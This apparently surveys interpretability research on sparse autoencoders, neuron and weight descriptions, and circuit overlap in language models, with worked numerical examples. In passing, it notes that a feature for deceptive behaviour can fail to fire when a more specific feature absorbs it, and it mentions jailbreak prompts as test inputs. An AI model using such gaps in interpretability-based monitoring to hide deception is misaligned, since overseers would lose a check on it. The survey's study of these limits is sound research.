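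Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an artificial example with four known features. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the general one, the SAE's general feature switched off whenever its specific feature was on, and the specific feature's direction came to include the general one's. This lowered the average number of active features from 0.40 to 0.35 while the reconstruction stayed perfect. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

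An ordinary description length has the same fault. The table gives the description lengths for only the general feature and the specific feature that depends on it.

| Arrangement | Average active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Both features on together, coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| General feature off when the specific one is on | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Both on together, specific one sent only if the general one is on | 0.30 | 0.992 |

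The last arrangement is a tree, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for cases such as "animal" and "bird". If there is no animal, the receiver knows there is no bird, so the sender can leave that out. The tree has no holes and the shortest code, but its code is less than 2% shorter than the code with absorption. A researcher who minimised description length without building the tree into the SAE would get absorption again.

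Chanin and colleagues found the "short" case in an SAE with about 16,000 features, 59 of them active per token, for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. One feature detects words that start with S fairly well but doesn't fire on "short". Another feature, for the word "short" in any spelling, points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much in that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed only its "starts with S" part, ablating it had no significant effect.

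"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concludes that changing an SAE's size or sparsity won't fix it. A feature's failures to fire matter most to people who use it as a detector. If a feature for deceptive behaviour is off, the behaviour may be absent, or a more specific feature may have fired instead.

### Too few active features

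SAE designers usually treat the number of latents active on each input as a matter of taste, since a lower number makes explanations easier to read and a higher one makes them more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that one value is correct and that most published SAEs are below it.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example, five known features are each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution, but with an average of 1.8 active features. If one feature tended to occur with the other four, training mixed some of its direction into the SAE's direction for each of the others. If it tended not to occur with them, training mixed in some of the opposite direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that most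 concepts in language seldom occur together, so an SAE's feature for French poetry could end up containing a little of the opposite of the Harry Potter direction.

The mixing happens because it reduces the error. In a larger example with 50 features, 11 of which are active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers who used the usual method, comparing error at equal sparsity, would reject the correct dictionary. Counting bits wouldn't help either, because the mixed dictionary is the same size, has the same number of active features and leaves less error to correct.

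Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the directions in a dictionary overlap on average. Mixing features makes these directions overlap more, so the overlap should be low near the right number of active features per input. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose steeply when fewer than about 200 features were active on average. SAEs with about 200 active features were also the best at detecting known concepts with a few features. Published SAEs often have fewer than 100 active features.

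As its inventors say, the measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because the overlap can stay low over a wide range of values. The earlier absorption study also found that the clearest first-letter features came from SAEs with only 25 to 100 active features, but it cautions against treating this range as optimal in general. The right number may differ between concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single setting can be too high for some features and too low for others.

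Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's result makes low per-input counts harder to defend. With 32,768 features and 7 bits per activation, 50 active features take at most 1,100 bits per token, and 200 take at most 4,400. If 200 is about right for these models, the code with 50 is shorter partly because its features are mixtures. They add that MDL can't choose the number of active features for a dictionary of fixed size, because Ayonrinde's method compares only SAEs with nearly equal errors. Fel and colleagues avoid this restriction by counting the error in bits, but nobody seems to have checked whether their formula would pick the correct number in these examples.

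### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a network had one correct list of features, larger dictionaries should get closer to it. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They sorted each larger SAE's features by how closely their directions matched any direction in a smaller SAE.

Adding features from the larger SAE that had no close match in the smaller one usually reduced the smaller SAE's error, because they supplied information it had missed. Adding features that did have a close match usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then contained the same information twice. But when the researchers used these features to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, both the error and the average number of active features fell. A larger dictionary therefore contains some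 new information, as well as information the smaller one already had, divided up so that fewer features are active at once.

Some features in the larger SAEs closely matched several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary to take such features apart. It broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. They conclude that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

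The total number of features in an SAE is therefore partly the designer's choice. A dictionary of 30 million features doesn't mean that the network has 30 million concepts, since a smaller dictionary with more active features per input might hold much of the same information. Someone who wants a smaller dictionary could leave out a feature for Einstein and represent him with the features "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" instead.

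### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for splitting and absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Training asks the first small group of features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The total loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

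Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂ₘ uses every feature. If "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not, the general feature has to fire on "short", because no other feature in its group can supply that information. General features therefore still fire on all the cases they cover, and specific ones add detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example that, without such groups, separate features for commas, periods and question marks may leave no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category.

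A nested dictionary lets a reader choose the total number of features after training. The smallest group gives a rough account of the layer, and the larger groups add detail. But the smallest group is a narrow SAE, and according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SAEs that are too narrow also mix correlated features. Nesting also tends to raise the number of features active per input at the same error, because a general feature and a specific one are now both active on the same input.

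*Tree SAE* (2026) changes the training to learn a hierarchy of features, and *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several redundant features. Both address faults that a plain sparsity penalty encourages, which suggests that few researchers still think having few active features per input is enough by itself.

### Random directions and repeated training

A short description of the activations may say little about what the network has learned. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. An SAE could therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" in such a network and describe its activations in fewer bits than the raw numbers take, but the regularity would come from the text. This worry predates SAEs. Fel and colleagues recall that some older methods for marking the important parts of an image gave similar results even after researchers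 randomised the network's weights.

A related test uses a randomised dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features, and it would help if researchers also reported description lengths and other scores for randomised dictionaries.

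Training the same SAE from two random starting points can produce different dictionaries. If both give equally short descriptions, description length gives no reason to prefer either. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement between runs to the encoder, which estimates the activations in a single step. Their method drops the encoder. For each input, it searches for the activations that best balance reconstruction error against sparsity, then uses them to update the dictionary.

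The first tests used artificial data in which the true features were known and equally common. An SAE with a fixed number of active features learned directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones (1 is a perfect match) when there were about 3,000 true features, and 0.18 when there were about 12,000. The new method was nearly perfect in all 16 artificial settings. On two vision models and two language models, two runs of the new method agreed with each other 17.6% better on directions and 35.9% better on activations than the average for six kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs.

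This also makes the selection rule easier to write down. A one-line instruction to find the best sparse combination of the dictionary's directions replaces the 19.2 million encoder weights of an SAE like the GPT-2 one. But the instruction takes far more computation to carry out, and a reader can't tell at a glance which features it will select.

If the features belong to the network, different runs must find the same ones. In the artificial data, runs that agreed more also recovered the true features better. But two runs can make the same mistake. Absorption lowers the loss, so training favors absorbing the same features in every run. Choi and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their artificial data, because they drew the features independently and absorption needs features that depend on each other.

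It is also hard to tell whether two runs agree. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same direction without ever being active together, and that features with perpendicular directions can always be active together. If a second run splits a feature into four equal parts, the similarity between the feature's activations and those of each part is only 0.5, even though the parts together contain everything the feature did. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore match each feature to several counterparts in proportion to how active they are, so that a split feature isn't counted as lost.

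### Separate costs for parts and meanings

The methods so far count the bits a machine would need. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add the cost of saying what the parts mean. Ayonrinde is one of the co-authors. Their total has two terms:

description length = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the amount of description needed to specify each component and how the components connect. Interpretation complexity is the amount needed to put the components' behaviour into terms that a person understands. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be accurate within a tolerance that the user sets. It has to reproduce both what each part does and the network's final output, so it can't describe a part merely as "a mathematical function".

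They derive a parsimony criterion from this. Replacing one breakdown of a network with a more compact one improves the explanation only if the reduction in representation is at least as large as any increase in interpretation. Suppose a new breakdown cuts the representation from 1,000 bits to 700. If the bits needed for interpretation rise from 400 to 600, the total falls from 1,400 to 1,300 and the change is worthwhile. If they rise to 750, the total rises to 1,450 and the compression has made the network harder to understand.

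Connections also add to the length of the description. Dividing a complicated part into simple ones makes each part shorter to describe but adds connections between them, and Gauderis and colleagues warn that with enough connections nobody could put the parts back together.

Each component adds to the description length once, however many inputs the network processes, because the description is of the network itself. The message about GPT-2, by contrast, described a stream of its activations. The total number of components therefore matters in full here, and more data doesn't reduce the dictionary's contribution. The formula doesn't include the number of components active on one input, although a researcher can bring it in by choosing a code that gives sparse representations shorter descriptions.

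Interpretation complexity depends on the person. A chemist and a lawyer would need different numbers of bits for the same feature, and Gauderis and colleagues don't offer a way to measure it. They focus on reducing representation complexity and give a condition under which this is safe: the code must rank representations by ease of interpretation. Compression then always helps, but only because the condition already requires the more compact version to be at least as easy to interpret.

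Gauderis and colleagues base their hope that the condition often holds on a conjecture, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. According to this principle, people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its world, because such a system has probably found regularities that people use too. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and their theorems don't depend on it. If it is false for some network, that network's most compact description could still consist of parts that no one can put into words.

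## Whether a part means the same thing on every input

A large dictionary of features is worth learning only if each feature means the same thing on every input. Reading 25,000 features takes a person hundreds of hours, but they can then use what they learned on every later input. If each feature had ten unrelated meanings in ten kinds of text, they would have to learn 250,000 meanings and a rule for telling which one applies. If the meanings changed with every input, every short explanation would need its own dictionary, and the whole set of explanations would be no better than a lookup table.

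Neither the per-input count nor the total count can show whether a feature means the same thing on every input. A feature that fires on 1% of inputs adds 0.01 to the average per-input count and 1 to the total, whether it has one meaning or ten.

### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a researcher who looks at only one collection of text can easily find a clear pattern in what activates a neuron and wrongly conclude that the neuron has a single meaning. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages reported events on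 particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with random sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, had a pattern 82% of the time, about as often as the neurons.

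Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences covers a different region, so different neighbours lie furthest along the same direction. This makes a pattern among the top sentences weak evidence about what a direction represents.

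Some meanings did carry over. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. For about 6% of pairs, the word's frequency changed in the same direction in both collections, roughly twice the share expected if the collections were unrelated.

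The study is weaker evidence about the neurons in MLP layers, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 positions in the list of numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence. The number at each position is a sum of contributions from many MLP neurons. Shone and Dunlap still list the study among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

### Text outside the tests

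*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) raised a similar worry about Goodfire's new studies of neurons. One reason to interpret a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that holds for ordinary text may fail. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, rare tokens that provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. It identifies a gap in the evidence but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail.

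*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives direct evidence that the meaning of a direction can shift. It examined directions that match concepts such as factuality, and found that a model could represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end. This happened to information that the conversation was about, while the representation of unrelated information generally stayed the same. Pushing the activations along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. Perhaps the direction has the stable meaning "true according to this conversation", but someone who had labelled it "true" would still misread it.

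SAE features have the same weakness, because they are trained only to reconstruct the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature that seems to have a clear role in text where gender and profession usually go together, but may do something else in text where they don't. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature can correctly stay off for unfamiliar inputs and still miss many cases of its own concept. On a set of photographs, the best combinations of features from two kinds of SAE identified the right class with F1 scores of 0.897 and 0.752. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A simple classifier that used the original activations scored 0.998, although it had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

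### How many jobs a neuron has

Whether a part has one meaning depends partly on how broad a meaning can be. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the categories are broad groups such as mammals, but two if each species is its own category.

A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks may also seem to mix two concepts when it only detects the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons on words with several senses. For neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form rather than representing two unrelated concepts. In SAEs for GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of features failed to separate different senses of the same word. One feature is labeled as detecting adjectives and adverbs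 for sound or scale, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs and for 232 words with several senses, including "foot" and "church".

Cammarata estimates how many jobs the neurons of Qwen3-32B have, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% did not yet make sense. If these figures are right, the number of meanings to learn is only slightly larger than the number of poles. Because each neuron has two poles, it can have two main jobs even when each pole has only one. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job per pole.

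The estimate differs greatly from the results in 2023, when the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in Bricken and colleagues' ratings, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models. The tools can still make a neuron look less interpretable than it is. Some firings of a neuron for the Titanic seemed unrelated to the ship until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed the word because it used only the preceding text.

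The number also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. When the Titanic neuron fires weakly, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. Cammarata looked only at strong activations in smaller samples and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That is a looser standard than having one job, because a mixture can have a reason behind it. In what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron picks up new patterns during training that build on earlier ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The history makes the combination easy to remember, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

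Other researchers still find neurons that are hard to sum up. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in the smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions fall into several well-separated groups. These examples don't show how common such neurons are, so they can't confirm or contradict the 90% estimate. The Gemma model also has less than a hundredth of Qwen3-32B's parameters, and Cammarata expects neurons in smaller networks to cover broader concepts. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

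### Predicting when a neuron fires

A neuron that responds to varied texts might still have the same function in all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's firings primarily by what the neuron does and secondarily by topic. They trace which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons it affected, then cluster similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the great majority of the neuron's effect. Others had a few modes, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

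A list of modes makes a neuron understandable, but someone who sees the Colorado neuron in an explanation still has to use the surrounding neurons to work out which mode is active. The neuron's meaning depends on context, though in a limited way that a person can learn.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Three tests measured how well another model could use these descriptions:

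- In the detection test, the model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the simulation test, the model predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched off the real neuron, put in the predicted activations and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired.
- In the synthesis test, the model wrote new text that was meant to activate the neuron. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

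Random text makes detection fairly easy. A description that mentions Colorado will separate travel guides to Denver from random passages, even if the neuron fires only for Colorado's sports teams. The 95% would also mean less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

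Simulation is a harder test because the model has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and mistakes count in proportion to their effect on the network. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this test. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean it undid about 0.006. This result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which leaves out the 94% of activations in between.

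The synthesis test is the best answer to Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning, because a description that only summarised one collection of text would be unlikely to help anyone write text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in that collection. But the test shows only that the description gives one way to activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to two kinds of input, a description of either kind could pass.

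### One concept at a time

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's output as its activation multiplied by a fixed vector. The neuron therefore always pushes the network's activations along the same line, and only the strength and sign of the push vary with the input. This makes a description of the vector a natural candidate for a meaning that stays the same on every input.

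The figure of 1% or fewer counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds *at once*, so it describes single inputs. A neuron could have ten unrelated functions that never occur in the same place. It would never be counted, because it adds only one concept each time it fires, but a reader would still have to learn all ten functions. The finding does show that when such a neuron is active, its contribution is usually clear enough to read.

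The neuron that adds "John" does so in two unrelated contexts, password cracking and the Bible. "Adds John" correctly describes what it contributes in both, but a description that predicts when it fires would have to mention both contexts. An automated description of its triggers didn't mention John at all.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They report that further training reuses the functions neurons learned earlier, which suggests that a description can outlast some changes to the model. But a fixed vector can still have different effects, depending on how later layers process it. In the study of conversations, the effect of pushing along the same direction changed as the conversation went on.

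### One description for one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the question directly for weights by asking whether one short description can identify all the places in a model's training text where a given weight matters. Two of their four models were sparse, with about 98% or 99% of their weights fixed at zero, and the other two were ordinary dense models.

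The procedure for each weight has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and compare the model's predictions with the originals at every token.
2. Show a language model the places where the predictions changed most, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions as small programs that return true or false for any token.
3. Switch the weight off everywhere except where a description is true, then everywhere except where it is false, and measure the loss both times.

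Let L be the normal loss and L₀ the loss with the weight off everywhere. Let L₊ be the loss when the weight works only where the description is true, and L₋ the loss when it works only where the description is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₊ − L) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₋ − L) / (L₀ − L)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If keeping the weight only where the description is true brings the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the description is false brings the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A score of at least 0.75 passes.

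A description that is always true would have a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a perfect score, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any description that is true for more than half of all tokens. This coverage cap should also keep random descriptions from scoring more than about 0.5. For example, a description that is true at a random 40% of tokens recovers about 40% of the effect and scores about 0.4.

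One weight in the sparse model of Python code passes the test easily. Its description, "the token is 'import' or 'from'", has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the strictest measure, the researchers scored each description on ten more text samples. A weight counted as robust only if its average score was at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

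| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small general language model, looks much like the illusion in BERT. Nearly all the descriptions that seemed to work fitted the text they were based on better than they fitted the weight.

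The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12–31% of weights, which matches none of the rates for the models as a whole. The nearest figure in the body, 20–30%, covers only the nonzero weights in the sparse models that have a large effect on the loss. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the right figures for nonzero weights in general. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this is almost entirely because they count zero weights as explained. In a model where 99% of weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the share explained from 99% to 99.15%.

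The low rates for the dense models don't show that their weights change meaning from input to input. A dense model distributes its computation over so many weights that most have very little effect individually, and none of the weights sampled from Pythia-70m had a large effect. When the effects are this small, the test has little to measure. The comparison does suggest that single weights are poor components for explaining dense models, whether or not neurons are good components.

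### What the descriptions leave out

At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model have no robust description. Some may have a clear role that the small programs can't easily express, such as responding to a person's name. One weight in the Python model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a quotation is still open. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, because opening and closing quotation marks look the same. When the program could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Four language models wrote descriptions for the same weights, and their pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, but all four ranked the networks in the same order.

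Even a good description of a weight covers when it matters but not what it computes. Judged by its activations, the speech-verb neuron in the sparse story model detects words such as "whispered" and "announced", but that simple label hides much of what its input weights do. Of the 20 input weights with the strongest effects, six respond to speech verbs and increase the neuron's activation. Others decrease it for verbs such as "thought" or for "would" and "could", and seven respond to commas and full stops. Describing the weights gives a fuller account than describing the neuron, but it leaves the reader with 20 components to understand instead of one.

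That neuron has 66 other nonzero input weights, whose effects were too small to measure. Weak activations pose the same problem for Goodfire's descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues can remove most weak activations with only a small average rise in loss, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare input. Small effects can also add up. If 10,000 weights each changed the loss by one millionth in the same direction, switching them off together could change it by 0.01, more than 20 times the effect of the weight for "import" and "from".

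## Whether explanations of single cases add up to one of the whole

Sets of explanations with 100 components each can differ greatly in their total number of distinct components, even if every component keeps its meaning from one input to the next. If 20 components recur in every explanation and the other 80 are new each time, 1,000 explanations include 20 + 80 × 1,000 = 80,020 distinct components. If every explanation instead draws its 100 from the same pool of 5,000, the total can never exceed 5,000.

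A reader can tell the two cases apart by counting the new components in each explanation. With random draws from the pool, 50 explanations cover about 3,180 components and 200 cover about 4,910, so the 201st adds only about two new ones. Without the pool, the thousandth explanation has as many new components as the second, 80, so studying single cases never adds up to an understanding of the whole network.

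### How much circuits overlap

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 prompts that it completes with "during" and checked whether the same features were active on each. A general feature for saying "during" would have been active on all 12, but no feature was. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Simplified diagrams can hide this lack of overlap, because two diagrams can each show a group of features for saying "during" even when the groups have no features in common.

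In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured overlap over many more cases in DeiT-III, an image classifier whose internal activations Zhang divided into 74,160 nodes. For each of 100 kinds of object, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image shows that object, with all other nodes held at their average values. The circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. Around 1,970 nodes were in at least 90 of the 100 circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share.

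This common core makes up 18% of an average circuit, close to the 20 in 100 of the opening example. The other 9,150 or so nodes can't all be new for each class, because the network would run out of nodes at the eighth. Even so, if each circuit's remaining nodes were random, 100 circuits would together use practically every node in the network. A dictionary of 30 million features leaves much more room for explanations that hardly overlap.

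The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. Zhang deleted 70% of the model's weights. Restoring the deleted weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number from other classes' circuits undid at most 42%.

Overlap is useful only if the shared components explain something. In one attempt to explain GPT-2 small's predictions with circuits of SAE features, the components often failed to do so. The method uses derivatives to estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and how much of that contribution passes through each later feature. The feature with the largest effect just before the output fitted the model's top prediction on only two of five prompts, "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", which the model completes with "Again" at 95% probability, the top feature was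 for capitalised transition words.

The connections explained even less. The feature for closing parentheses and the feature for "question" each had three main inputs from earlier features, two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. They shared two of these inputs, but the shared features had no evident connection to parentheses or Shakespeare. The researchers concluded that SAEs trained on one layer at a time can't be chained into full explanations, and that methods spanning several layers are probably necessary. Five prompts can't establish this in general, but they show that finding readable features doesn't guarantee that the circuit connecting them will be readable.

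### From one prompt to every prompt

Combining explanations of single prompts requires the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In an attribution graph, the strength of a connection is the product of an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a weight, which doesn't. Dunefsky and colleagues separated these two factors in their 2024 work on transcoders. This suggests that researchers could move from single prompts to the whole network by ignoring the activations and listing the weights between all pairs of features. These are called virtual weights because the network doesn't store them individually. Researchers calculate them by multiplying the network's matrices and the features' directions.

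Some of the virtual weights in Haiku make sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 get input from features for adding 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and features for harmful requests in general get input from features for particular kinds of harm. But most of the virtual weights are hard to understand. Part of the difficulty is that features also affect each other through attention, by routes that change with the prompt. The rest comes from superposition.

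Suppose that a network has three features, A, B and C, and only needs to pass each one on unchanged. Three connections would be enough, from A to A, B to B and C to C. But the activations between the two layers have room for only two numbers, so the features' directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight between two features depends on the angle between their directions:

| | To A | To B | To C |
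|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only A is active, with a value of 1, the next layer receives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only A is active in the next layer. A graph of the active features on this input therefore has one connection, while the description of the whole network has nine. If A and B are both active with a value of 1, each reduces the other by 0.5, so each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1.

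*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the six unwanted connections interference weights. They exist only because the features share too little space, and they make the model's predictions worse or at best don't help. They grow in number much faster than the useful connections. In one of the paper's examples, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each is active 2% of the time. The network needs 100 connections but can have up to 9,900 others. An input activates two features on average, and if the same two are active in the output, a graph of that input has only four connections.

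The 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder form up to 450 trillion pairs, while the 235 active on an average token form at most about 27,500. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was a main reason for studying attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time. The graphs are therefore readable partly because they omit the interference weights that make the whole network hard to understand.

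Filtering out the interfering connections is difficult because their weights can be the same size as useful ones, so a researcher can't just drop the small weights. When Olah and colleagues trained the same toy model twice from different starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interfering weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Few people can afford to train a large model twice, though. Another filter would keep only connections between features that are often active together. That would remove much of the interference, but it would also remove connections through which one feature keeps another off, since those two are never active together. For example, Haiku's features for familiar names suppress its features for being unable to answer.

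### Every connection in a tiny model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to separate the useful connections from the rest in a real language model with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They described its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

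A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. A weight's size did not reliably predict either. For example, the model can finish "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections usually cancel this weight's effect, and whenever it does change a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

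Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights:

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing most of the connections hurt performance only slightly, but even the smallest version that still performed well has 17 times as many connections as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original has parameters, made performance much worse.

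Ranking the weights better might not help much, because many of them are useful. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. A reader who accepts less detail could keep far fewer. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. The estimate also assumes that removing many weights together does no more harm than removing them one at a time.

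In the three-feature example, removing interference leaves a sparse network, but here it leaves tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect they chose the wrong components, and that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, might give simpler connections. Some of their transcoder's features also had several meanings. Better components might make the whole description short, but the experiment gives no evidence that such components exist.

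### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with small language models for Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The weights are the same for every input, so this limits the total number of connections in the network.

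They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did well enough with every other node held at its average value over the training text. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model made the model much worse at the task.

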